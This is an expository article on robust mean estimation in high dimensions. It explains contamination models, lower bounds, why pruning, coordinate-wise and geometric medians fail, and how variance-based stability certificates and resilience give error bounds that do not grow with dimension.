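# Robust mean estimation in high dimensions: error bounds that do not grow with dimension when data is adversarially corrupted

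## What is robust mean estimation, and what counts as success?

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating the mean of a distribution from a sample in which some of the points are wrong. The wrong points may come from a broken instrument, a typing error or a person who planted them, and the estimator doesn't know which they are. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and for about fifty years they have had good solutions when each point is a single number. Kamath (2025) recounts in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that when each point has many numbers, every method before 2016 either took time exponential in the number of dimensions or had an error that grew with it. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and separately Lai, Rao and Vempala, published fast estimators whose error grew very little or not at all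 with dimension.

Estimating a mean also matters because other procedures rely on means. Linear regression and gradient descent, the standard way to train a machine learning model, both average quantities over the data. Robust mean estimation is therefore relevant to data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change the trained model.

### Points, directions and spread

A data point is a list of d numbers, called its coordinates, such as d genetic measurements of one person or d pixel values of one picture. A sample contains n such points. The mean μ is the point made up of the average of each coordinate. The error of an estimate is its Euclidean distance from μ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Small errors in many coordinates add up, so an error of 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates gives a total error of 10.

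In more than one dimension, a cloud of points can be narrow in one direction and wide in another. The variance along a unit vector v is the variance of the numbers obtained by projecting each point onto v. The widest direction may not be a coordinate axis. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and are always equal, the variance along the diagonal between their axes is 2.

The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance in every direction. It is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j records how coordinates i and j vary together, and the variance along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv. The largest variance over all directions is the top eigenvalue of Σ, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector. A computer can find both quickly, even though there are infinitely many directions.

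σ denotes an upper bound on the standard deviation of the genuine data in every direction, so no eigenvalue of its covariance exceeds σ². This is a much weaker condition than requiring all points to lie within σ of the mean. In 10,000 dimensions, a Gaussian (bell-curve) point with standard deviation 1 in every direction typically lies about 100 from the mean, because its squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average about 1.

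With clean data, the sample mean is off by about σ/√n in each coordinate, so its Euclidean error over d coordinates is about σ√(d/n). No other estimator improves on that rate by more than a constant factor.

A single corrupted point can shift the sample mean arbitrarily far, because moving one of n points by a distance T moves the mean by T/n, and T has no limit. In a sample of 1,000, one point that is off by a million shifts the mean by a thousand.

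### What the adversary may do

Researchers usually assume that an adversary corrupts up to a fraction ε of the data in the most harmful way possible, which avoids having to guess how the data will go wrong. The genuine points are called inliers and the adversary's points are called outliers, though a clever adversary will often avoid placing outliers far from the inliers.

Peter Huber proposed the mildest of the standard corruption models in 1964. Each data point is an independent draw from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE, where D is the distribution of interest and E is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary must choose E before the sample is drawn, and can add bad points but not remove good ones.

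Contamination in total variation distance lets the adversary remove probability as well as add it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and the adversary may replace D with any distribution within distance ε of it. In effect, the adversary can take up to ε of D's probability from anywhere, perhaps the whole right tail, and put it somewhere else. The adversary still makes this choice before the samples are drawn. This model also covers cases with no adversary, such as when a statistician assumes a Gaussian and the true distribution is only close to one.

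In the strong contamination model, an adversary who knows which algorithm will run inspects all n clean points and replaces any εn of them with points of its choice. *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes this as a natural model of a data-poisoning attack. An estimator that works in this model also works in the two weaker ones, with a slightly larger ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) instead uses "strong contamination" for an adversary who sees the clean points but can only add to them.

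Seeing the sample before corrupting it gives an adversary little advantage if data is plentiful. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that works against an adversary who commits in advance can be made to work against one who sees the sample. The method is to collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it, which works because the adversary must choose its corruptions before the subsample is drawn. Their bound on the larger sample's size grows as n⁴, where n is the original size, times a factor that depends on how many different values a point can take. They also show that some increase is unavoidable. Estimating how many values a uniform distribution covers takes roughly √m samples against an adversary who deletes points without seeing the sample and roughly m against one who sees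 it first, where m is the number of possible values.

### One dimension: the median and the trimmed mean

When d = 1, the median is a robust estimate of the mean for Gaussian data. If an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the points, the worst case is that all the removed points were on one side of the median and all the new ones are on the other. The corrupted median therefore stays between the clean sample's quantiles at 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. A Gaussian has density about 0.4/σ near its centre, so corruption shifts the median by at most about 2.5εσ for small ε. With 5% of the data corrupted, the median can be off by about an eighth of a standard deviation, plus the ordinary sampling error of order σ/√n, however far away the bad points are.

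The median is a poor estimate of the mean when data is skewed. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has its median near 0.69, and no amount of clean data closes that gap. The usual remedy is the trimmed mean, which discards a little more than a fraction ε of the points at each end and averages the rest. Any outlier that survives the trimming lies among genuine points, so it can shift the average only modestly. However, trimming also removes the genuine tails. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* bounds the resulting error. If deleting any 2ε′ share of the distribution (ε′ being the share cut at each end) shifts its mean by at most η, then the trimmed mean errs by at most η, given enough data.

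Trimming requires a rough estimate of ε, but the median does not. If both ε and σ are unknown, no method achieves the best error for general data with bounded variance, because a few distant points could equally well be planted by an adversary or be rare large values from a distribution with a larger σ.

### The floors

More data reduces sampling error, but corruption sets a minimum error that no estimator can beat, even with infinitely many points and unlimited running time. The argument always uses two distributions with different means that the adversary can turn into the same distribution. Nothing in the corrupted data shows which of the two it came from, so in at least one case the estimator errs by at least half the distance between the means.

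If two distributions X and Y are within total variation distance 2ε, an adversary who can both add and remove samples can make them indistinguishable. The adversary turns either one into the half-and-half mixture of the two, which is within ε of each. An adversary who can only add samples can make X and Y indistinguishable only if they are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

Two Gaussians of standard deviation σ whose means differ by a small δ are at total variation distance of about 0.4δ/σ. This distance stays below 2ε as long as δ is at most about 5εσ, so the error must be at least half that, about 2.5εσ. For small ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out the bound as √(2π)·εσ when the adversary adds and removes points, and half of that, √(π/2)·εσ, when it only adds them. The median achieves both bounds.

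Suppose the inliers are only sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. They could follow a Gaussian with its far right tail removed, where that tail holds about ε of the probability. The tail begins about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, up to a constant, so removing it lowers the mean by an amount of order εσ√log(1/ε). The adversary can add points that restore the tail, making the observed data look like an ordinary Gaussian. The data would look the same if the left tail had been removed and restored instead. A statistician who knows only that the inliers are sub-Gaussian therefore can't rule out either case, though knowing they were Gaussian would rule out both.

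If we assume only that the inliers' variance is at most σ², no estimator can guarantee an error below order σ√ε. Suppose the inliers all sit at 0, and an adversary adds points at σ/√ε until they make up a share ε of the data. The result has the same distribution as clean data with a share 1 − ε at 0 and a share ε at σ/√ε. That clean distribution has mean σ√ε and variance just under σ², so it also satisfies the assumption. An estimator can't tell the two cases apart, and their means differ by σ√ε.

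The table compares these floors and includes an intermediate case from *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, in which the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is at most σ⁴. The numbers leave out constant factors.

| Assumption on the inliers | Floor | Floor at ε = 0.01, σ = 1 | One-dimensional method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | εσ | 0.010 | median |
| Sub-Gaussian | εσ√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | trimmed mean |
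| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4)·σ | 0.032 | trimmed mean |
| Bounded variance | σ√ε | 0.100 | trimmed mean |

Without any assumption on the distribution, the error has no limit. In the bounded-variance example, putting the ε share of points at M instead of σ/√ε makes the two means differ by εM, and M can be as large as we like. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives an example in which corruption makes an easy problem impossible. For each number x, there is a distribution with mean x that takes the value x with probability ε and is otherwise spread out so that no other value ever repeats. In clean data, any value that occurs twice must be x. An adversary who moves the ε share of points at x elsewhere removes all information about x from the sample.

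The argument explains why ε must stay below one half if the estimator is to give a single answer. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so at ε = 1/2 the adversary can make any two distributions indistinguishable. When the bad data may be the majority, it is more natural to work with the good fraction, α = 1 − ε, and ask for a short list of answers that contains one close to the truth. One half is also the best possible breakdown point, the largest corrupted fraction at which an estimator's error stays bounded. The one-dimensional median attains it, and the sample mean has a breakdown point of zero. But the breakdown point measures only whether the error is finite, and in high dimensions a finite error can be too large to be useful.

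### What "dimension-independent" means

All these lower bounds also hold in d dimensions, since an adversary can always corrupt the data along only one direction. For a Gaussian with known covariance, they do not grow with d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator with error of order εσ in any dimension, but its running time is exponential in d. Faster methods, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, can have an error of order εσ√d.

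Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, settled the order of the best possible error under strong contamination for every ε below one half. For Gaussian inliers with the same known variance σ² in every direction, the best expected squared error is, up to constant factors, the larger of

σ²d / (n(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e / (1 − 2ε)).

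The left-hand term is sampling error. It depends on d, shrinks as n grows, and equals the error that clean data would give with n(1 − 2ε) points instead of n. The sample in effect loses 2εn points because an adversary who controls εn points can cancel as many genuine ones. The right-hand term is the error due to corruption. It does not depend on d or n, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half, though only logarithmically. When ε stays well away from one half, the two terms reduce to σ²d/n and σ²ε².

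A dimension-independent guarantee is a bound of this shape:

error ≤ C · (σ√(d/n) + σ·f(ε)),

where the constant C and the function f are the same for every d. Depending on the assumptions and the algorithm, f(ε) might be ε, ε√log(1/ε) or √ε. The phrase describes the second term only. The first term is still there, and it is no worse than what clean data would cost.

The sample must still grow with the dimension. For a Gaussian, it takes about d/ε² points to bring the sampling error down to the level of the corruption error. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 points, and both terms are about 0.1σ. A hundred times more data would cut the sampling term to 0.01σ but leave the corruption term unchanged. An estimator whose corruption error grows as εσ√d would be off by about 3σ on the same problem, and by 100σ at a million dimensions, regardless of the sample size.

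For inliers of bounded covariance, the target error σ√ε is coarser, so about d/ε points should be enough. But the best known sample size is still a logarithmic factor above what clean data requires, according to the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025).

An algorithm succeeds if its error bound has this form, with f(ε) at or near the lower bound, and its running time is polynomial in n and d.

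## Why did earlier estimators get worse as the dimension grew?

In one dimension, an outlier that shifts the average a long way has to lie far from the other points, and trimming the ends removes it. In high dimensions, every genuine point lies far from the mean, so an outlier can lie just as far away without looking unusual. Many such outliers on the same side add up to a large error.

The following example shows how this affected the estimators available before 2016. The inliers are 900,000 draws from a Gaussian in d = 10,000 dimensions, with mean μ at the origin and variance 1 in every direction. An adversary adds 100,000 outliers, so the corrupted fraction is ε = 0.1. The sampling error is about 0.1, and the minimum error from corruption is about 0.14 in any dimension, so a good estimate should be within a few tenths of μ.

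### Outliers at an ordinary distance

An inlier lies about √d = 100 from μ, and that distance hardly varies. The squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations, each with variance 2, so its standard deviation is √20,000, or about 141, which makes the standard deviation of the distance itself only about 0.7. The inliers therefore form a thin shell around μ with almost nothing inside it. As d grows, the shell's radius grows as √d but its thickness stays the same.

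Suppose the adversary puts every outlier at the point (1, 1, …, 1). This point is √10,000 = 100 from μ, the same distance as a typical inlier. Each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean, and in any given coordinate about a third of the inliers are further out than that. So neither its distance nor any single coordinate identifies it as an outlier. But the outliers all lie in the same direction from μ, so they move the average of the data by 0.1 × 100 = 10, or ε√d in general.

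The outliers do this damage only because they pull the average in the same direction. If the adversary scattered them in random directions at distance 100, they would mostly cancel and move the average by about 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only has to find groups of outliers that pull in the same direction, and doesn't have to find every outlier, which may be impossible.

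Pruning, which discards points that are too far away and averages the rest, still leaves an error of about 10. The cutoff has to be at least about 100, because a cutoff of 99 would discard about 92% of the inliers, so the outliers at 100 survive. Pruning does limit the error, since without it a single point could move the average any distance. Kamath describes it as arguably the simplest of many methods whose error grows as a power of the dimension.

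Pruning would still fail if it also checked for repeated points. The adversary could set each coordinate of each outlier to 0.9 plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.44. The outliers would then all be different, each would still lie about 100 from μ, and they would move the average by 9 instead of 10.

An error of 10 puts the estimate ten standard deviations from the true mean along the direction of the error, so a Gaussian centred on the estimate would barely overlap the real one.

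### The median of each coordinate

The median works well in one dimension, so a natural idea is to take the median of each coordinate. In the example, each coordinate is a mixture of 90% standard Gaussian and 10% points at 1. Its median is the number m for which 0.9·Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard Gaussian below m. This gives m ≈ 0.14, which is the smallest error any estimator can guarantee in one dimension with this much corruption.

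The same error of 0.14 occurs in all 10,000 coordinates, so the total error is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. This is larger than the pruned mean's error and 100 times the floor.

This error depends on how the outliers line up with the coordinate axes. If the adversary had put them at (100, 0, …, 0), only the first coordinate would be wrong, and the total error would be 0.14. *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, a magazine account of the 2016 work, makes the same point about corruption along directions not aligned with an axis. Rotating the data at random before taking medians doesn't help much, because about 89% of the outliers' coordinates are still more than 0.14 from zero and the error is still about 13.

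Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, measured the loss by the number of outliers an estimator can tolerate before the error they cause exceeds its sampling error. For sample size n and dimension d, that number is of order √n for the coordinate-wise median and √(nd) for the best possible estimator. With a million samples in 10,000 dimensions, these are about 1,000 and 100,000 outliers.

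The coordinate-wise median is also a poor centre for pruning, which discards the points farthest from an estimate of μ. In the example, the median lies at distance 14 from μ in the direction of the outliers, so the outliers are at distance 86 from it and the inliers at about 101. Pruning around the median would therefore discard genuine data first.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point that minimises the sum of its distances to the data points. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, it does not depend on the choice of axes.

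The geometric median is more robust than the sample mean because it limits the pull of distant points. The sample mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so each point pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength proportional to its distance. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, gives no protection against this. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) points out that for a Gaussian with known covariance, maximum likelihood returns the sample mean. The geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances instead, so every point pulls with strength 1 however far away it is, and the estimate is the point where these pulls cancel.

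Suppose the estimate has moved a distance t from μ towards the outliers. The outliers make up a tenth of the data and all pull in the same direction, so their total pull, divided by the number of data points, is 0.1.

The inliers pull the estimate back towards μ only weakly. A typical inlier is about √(t² + d) from the estimate, but almost all of that distance is perpendicular to the line between μ and the outliers, and only t of it is in the direction of μ. The part of its unit pull directed towards μ is therefore t/√(t² + d), which is about 0.01 at t = 1. In one dimension, every inlier pulls with full strength in one direction or the other, and at t = 1 the net pull towards μ is 0.68 per inlier.

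The estimate settles where the two sides balance:

(1 − ε) · t/√(t² + d) = ε, which gives t = √d · ε/√(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, t is about 11.2. How far away the outliers are hardly matters, because their pull is the same at a distance of 100 as at a million.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, proved a lower bound by the same balance. Their inliers are Gaussian with variance 1 along every axis except one, where the variance is zero, and their outliers all sit at one point far out along that axis. If t is less than a small constant times ε√d, the inliers' pull is too weak to match the outliers', so the error is at least of order ε√d. The proof uses the whole distribution rather than a sample, so more data can't bring the error below this bound.

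The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, but its error in this example is still 11. In 10,000 dimensions, its error stays below 1 only if outliers make up less than about 1% of the data. Lai and colleagues considered its √d error growth the best that any polynomial-time algorithm had achieved before theirs.

### Using every direction

If we project every point onto the line from μ to the outliers, the inliers fall within a few units of 0, the outliers all land at 100, and the median of the projections is 0.14. But the statistician doesn't know which line to use. A pruning rule uses only lengths, which combine all 10,000 dimensions, and the coordinate-wise median uses only the 10,000 axes.

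An estimator avoids this problem if it is accurate in every direction. If an estimate differs from μ by the vector e, the length of e equals its projection onto its own direction, so an error of at most 0.3 in every direction means a total error of at most 0.3. But if only the errors along the axes are bounded, a bound of 0.14 on each still allows an error of 14 along the diagonal in 10,000 dimensions.

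*Introduction to Robust Statistics* builds an estimator on this fact:

1. For each unit vector v, project the data onto v and take the median m_v. The projection of a Gaussian is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so m_v is within about 0.14 of the projection of μ, wherever the outliers are.
2. Find a point whose projection onto every v is within 0.14 of m_v. At least one such point exists, because μ itself qualifies.
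3. Return that point. Along any direction, it and μ are both within 0.14 of the same median, so they are within 0.28 of each other.

These numbers leave out sampling error. The medians have to be accurate in all directions at once, which takes on the order of d/ε² points, about a million here. For inliers that are not Gaussian, replacing the median with a trimmed mean gives an error of the same order as the one-dimensional lower bound.

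No computer can take infinitely many medians, but a finite set of directions increases the error by only a constant factor if every direction is reasonably close to one in the set. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the share of directions within 60 degrees of any given one is below 10^−600. A set with a member that close to every direction therefore needs more than 10^600 members. The algorithm must compute a median for each direction in the set and then solve a linear program (a search for a point that satisfies a list of linear constraints) with at least as many constraints.

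### The Tukey median

In 1975, the statistician John Tukey proposed a more elegant way to use every direction. Any flat boundary through a point cuts the space in two. The point's Tukey depth is the smallest share of the data that any such cut leaves on one side, counting data on the boundary as part of that side. A point at the edge of the data has a depth near zero, because some cut leaves almost no data on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

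In the example, every cut through μ has at least half of the inliers on each side, so the depth of μ is 0.45. The pruned mean, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are all at least 10 away from μ in the direction of the outliers. A cut through any of them, perpendicular to that direction, has only the outliers on its far side, so each of these estimates has depth 0.1.

The same reasoning limits the error of the Tukey median wherever the adversary puts the outliers. The depth of μ is always at least 0.45. A cut through a point at distance r from μ, perpendicular to the line joining them, leaves a share 0.9·Φ(−r) of the data from the inliers on the side away from μ, plus at most 0.1 from the outliers. This total falls below 0.45 once r exceeds 0.28, so the Tukey median lies within 0.28 of μ.

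An adversary who can also remove points does more harm. For strong contamination with ε below 1/6, the University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) gives a bound of Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 3ε) plus sampling error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first term is 0.84 at ε = 0.1.

Chen and colleagues proved that the Tukey median's error is at most of order √(d/n) + ε for Gaussian data, which is the best possible rate. They believed this was the first error bound for the estimator under Huber contamination, although it dates from 1975.

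The table gives the error from corruption at ε = 0.1 in other dimensions, with the outliers again at (1, 1, …, 1) and sampling error left out.

| Estimator | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after discarding distant points | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 11 | 112 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4 | 14 | 140 |
| Tukey median | at most 0.28 | at most 0.28 | at most 0.28 |

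The Tukey median tolerates a smaller corrupted fraction than the one-dimensional median. If an adversary puts all the outliers at one very distant point, that point has depth ε. The depth of μ may be as low as (1 − ε)/2, so the distant point can be deeper than μ once ε passes 1/3. If the adversary can also remove inliers, the depth of μ may fall to 1/2 − ε, and the limit is 1/4. Earlier work had established the breakdown point of 1/3 for a broad class of symmetric distributions. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) proves that it falls to 1/4 for the same class when the adversary can also remove points, and that a different estimator, which searches for the nearest uncorrupted distribution, reaches 1/2.

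### Why nobody could compute it

Even finding the depth of a single candidate point is computationally hard. If we draw an arrow from the candidate to each data point, the depth is the smallest number of arrows that a cut through the candidate can leave on one side. Finding that cut amounts to finding the half of a sphere that contains the most arrows. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) identifies this as a problem Johnson and Preparata studied in 1978. It is NP-complete when the dimension is part of the input, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. Thorsten Bernholt showed in 2006 that computing the Tukey median itself is NP-hard.

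A randomised algorithm can find the Tukey median of n points in a plane in time of order n log n. But *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015) records that the first exact algorithms for higher dimensions took time of order n^(d−1) log n to find the depth of one point. That is more than 10^160 steps for 2,000 points in 50 dimensions. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* reports no case of anyone computing the Tukey median on a data set of moderate size in more than six dimensions.

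Approximation did not solve the problem either. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) describes an algorithm that finds a point with at least n/(4(d + 1)³) of the n data points on each side of every cut through it. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of d, though far more slowly than exponentially. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, the algorithm guarantees less than one data point on each side. A useful guarantee would have to exceed the corrupted fraction ε, because an adversary can give any distant location a depth of ε by putting the outliers there.

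However, the hardness results apply to arbitrary sets of points, and a sample that is 90% Gaussian is far from arbitrary. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues argue in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018) that this is how the 2016 algorithms avoid the hardness results. Those algorithms look for directions in which the data has too much variance and never compute the Tukey median. For mostly Gaussian data, their answer has to be close to the Tukey median because both are close to μ.

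For decades nobody knew how to exploit that gap. Peter Huber complained in a 1997 retrospective that researchers were designing algorithms to prove theorems about robustness rather than to run on data. He wanted methods that could handle "medium sized regression problems, with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so", and thought none of the recent proposals could. He joked in the conclusion to his book *Robust Statistical Procedures* that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer". He expected progress to come from heuristics and judgement rather than theorems and proofs.

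Until 2016, heuristics were the only way to avoid choosing between a fast estimator and an accurate one, and they had no guarantees.

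## Why is checking the variance enough to vouch for the mean?

To shift the average of a data set by δ in some direction, a share ε of the points must lie, on average, δ/ε away from μ in that direction. These points add at least ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction, so a small group can't shift the average far without adding a lot of variance. A computer can find the direction with the most variance, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, in one calculation.

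In the running example, 100,000 outliers at (1, 1, …, 1) shift the average of a million points by 10. Along any single axis they leave the variance at 0.99, slightly below the 1 of clean data. But they also give every pair of coordinates a covariance of 0.09, and along the diagonal these small covariances add up over 10,000 coordinates. The variance there is about 901, and the outliers account for 900 of it. (The formula δ²/ε gives 1,000 because it measures spread around μ. The variance is measured around the shifted average, which is 10 away, and this lowers the figure by 10² = 100.)

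The same arithmetic limits how far an adversary can shift the mean without raising the variance much. Suppose we accept the average only if no direction has variance above 1 + λ, with λ = ε log(1/ε) = 0.23. An excess variance of 0.23 corresponds to a shift of √(0.1 × 0.23), or about 0.15. The exact figure for an adversary who only adds points is 0.19, because the inliers are 90% of the data and contribute only 0.9 to the variance, which leaves 0.33 for the outliers. The threshold could hardly be lower here, because a clean Gaussian sample of a million points in 10,000 dimensions has a direction with variance of about 1.21 by chance alone.

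Low variance in every direction guarantees an accurate average, even if many outliers remain. Outliers scattered in random directions at distance 100 from μ have variance 1 in every direction, just as the inliers do, so no check on the variance will find them. But they barely move the average, so they are not what Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers". High variance is a warning, but the average may still be accurate. Outliers split evenly between two opposite points, each 100 from μ, add 1,000 to the variance along their line without moving the average.

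### Stability

So far we have assumed that the inliers' variance is about 1, but an adversary can lower it by deleting inliers. Suppose the sample is standard Gaussian along some direction v, and the adversary removes the rightmost tenth. The remaining points have mean −0.195 and variance 0.71. Putting the replacement points at −2.75 raises the variance to 1.23, just at the threshold. The average is then off by 0.45, instead of the 0.19 possible when the inliers' variance is 1. To bound the error from such attacks, we need to know how much any deletion can change the inliers' mean and variance.

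Stability is the condition that supplies this bound. Let S be the clean sample, before the adversary touches it, and suppose that the inliers have variance 1 in every direction. (If their covariance is known but different, a linear change of coordinates brings it to this form.) For δ ≥ ε, the set S is (ε, δ)-stable around μ if the following two conditions hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of S:

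- **Mean condition:** the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value.
- **Variance condition:** the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

Here v·(x − μ) is how far the point x lies from μ along v. Deleting any ε share of the points cannot move the mean by more than δ or change the variance in any direction by more than δ²/ε.

The definition of stability involves neither probability nor an adversary, so the analysis has two steps. The first is to prove that a clean random sample is very likely to be stable, and only this step uses probability. The second is to prove that an algorithm succeeds on every corruption of a stable sample, so it doesn't matter what the adversary saw or chose.

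For a Gaussian, the most harmful deletion removes a tail, which moves the mean by order δ = ε√log(1/ε), as in the lower bound for sub-Gaussian data. It also lowers the variance by order ε log(1/ε), which equals δ²/ε, because squared distances in the tail are of order log(1/ε). At ε = 0.1, deleting one tail moves the mean by 0.195 and deleting both ends lowers the variance by 0.38, and these exact values are close to the estimates. The same orders hold for any sub-Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction.

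A finite sample has to behave this way in all directions at once. To prove that it does, the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* compares the sample with the distribution at every cutoff along every direction. By the VC inequality, a standard result, the fraction of the sample beyond each cutoff is within η of the distribution's fraction once the sample has about d/η² points. A finer argument shows that about d/ε² points are enough for stability, up to logarithmic factors.

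If we know only that the inliers' variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε. The allowed change in variance, δ²/ε, is then a constant, so the variance condition only requires the variance to be bounded. This test cannot guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε. If the inliers had no variance along v, outliers could raise the variance there to 1 and still pass the test, and at ε = 0.1 they would shift the average by 0.33.

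The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Inliers | δ | Allowed change in variance | Points needed | Points at d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | ε log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Bounded fourth moment, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(3/4) | √ε | d/ε^(3/2) | 320,000 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | a constant | d/ε | 100,000 |

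With bounded variance alone, a clean sample may fail to be stable, however large it is. Suppose each inlier is 0 with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise lies at distance √(dn) from 0 along a random axis, on a random side. This distribution has variance exactly 1 in every direction. But a sample of n points contains at least one distant point with probability 63%, and one such point raises the sample's variance along its axis to about d. Diakonikolas and Kane's 2019 survey stated the stability result for the whole sample, and the textbook chapter restricts it to a subset of at least (1 − ε)n points. Stability of the subset is enough because the analysis can count the genuine points outside it as outliers, which at most doubles ε.

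### The certificate and its proof

Let S be an (ε, δ)-stable sample, and let T be the data after an adversary has replaced up to a fraction ε of its points. If the variance of T is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the mean of T is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of μ. The proof by Diakonikolas and Kane, given below with its constants, needs only the formula for the variance of a mixture of two groups.

1. Split T into the surviving inliers, a share 1 − ε, and the outliers, a share ε. (If the adversary replaced fewer points, count some inliers among the outliers.) Let D be the distance between the averages of the two groups. The average of T lies on the line between them, at distance εD from the survivors' average. By the mean condition, the survivors' average is within δ of μ. The error is therefore at most δ + εD, and it remains to bound D.

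2. Let v be the direction from one group's average to the other's. The variance of T along v is

   (1 − ε)·(variance of the survivors) + ε·(variance of the outliers) + ε(1 − ε)D².

3. This total is at most 1 + λ. The outliers' variance is at least 0. The survivors' variance is at least 1 − 2δ²/ε, because the variance condition gives 1 − δ²/ε around μ, and measuring around the survivors' own average instead lowers it by at most δ². Substituting these bounds gives

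   ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ λ + ε + 2δ²/ε.

4. Because δ ≥ ε, the lone ε on the right is at most δ²/ε. Because ε is below one half, 1 − ε is more than one half. So D² ≤ 2λ/ε + 6δ²/ε², and therefore εD ≤ √(2ελ) + √6·δ.

5. Adding the δ from step 1, the error is at most 3.5δ + 1.5√(ελ).

The dimension d does not appear in this argument. It affects only the number of points a sample needs to be stable. For a Gaussian at ε = 0.1, where δ is 0.195, the bound with λ = 0.23 is about 0.9 whether d is 10,000 or a million. The tail-deletion attack above caused an error of 0.45, so the constants are loose by a factor of two at most. The coordinate-wise median had an error of 14 in the same example.

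For inliers whose variance is merely bounded by 1, the University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) gives a version that one can evaluate directly. If Λ is the top eigenvalue of the corrupted data's covariance, the average of the corrupted data is at most

(√(2ε) + √(εΛ)) / (1 − ε)

from the average of the genuine points. In the running example Λ is 901 and the formula gives 11, while the actual shift is 10. Nobody needs to know μ to compute this number, only ε and the bound on the inliers' variance.

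The proof uses only the lower bound in the variance condition, which keeps deletions from reducing the variance too much. The upper bound, which limits the inliers' variance, matters when an algorithm has to decide which points to remove.

### Searching for a subset that passes

Corrupted data will often fail the test, but the surviving inliers always pass because the stability of the clean sample gives them low variance in every direction. Kamath turns this into an estimator that computes the top eigenvalue of the covariance of every subset of (1 − ε)n points and returns the average of any one subset that passes.

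The subset may still contain up to εn outliers, but at least (1 − 2ε)n of its points are genuine. It is therefore itself a corrupted version of the clean sample, with a corrupted fraction of at most 3ε. The certificate applies to it as long as the clean sample is stable at that level, though the error grows by a constant factor.

A million points have about 10^141,000 subsets of 900,000, so no computer can search them all. The method still improves on the Tukey median, because checking a candidate subset takes one eigenvalue calculation, whereas checking a candidate for the Tukey median is computationally hard.

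Diakonikolas and Kane extend the search from subsets to weightings, where each point's weight is at most 1/((1 − ε)n) and the weights sum to 1. The certificate also holds for the weighted average. Blending two allowed weightings gives another allowed weighting, which is not true of subsets, so an algorithm can adjust the weights gradually. Filtering does this and finds a good weighting in polynomial time.

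### Resilience

The overlap between subsets also gives a robust estimate without using variance. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, used only the mean condition. A set S is (r, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of S has its mean within r of μ.

Suppose n corrupted points contain an unknown set S of (1 − ε)n genuine points that is (r, ε/(1 − ε))-resilient around μ. The estimator looks for any set S′ of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient with the same two numbers around some centre μ′, and returns μ′. At least one such set exists, because S itself qualifies. The argument that μ′ is close to μ has three steps:

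1. S and S′ each leave out εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n.
2. The shared points are at least a fraction (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − ε/(1 − ε) of S, and the same fraction of S′.
3. The mean of the shared points is therefore within r of μ, because S is resilient, and within r of μ′, because S′ is. So μ and μ′ are at most 2r apart.

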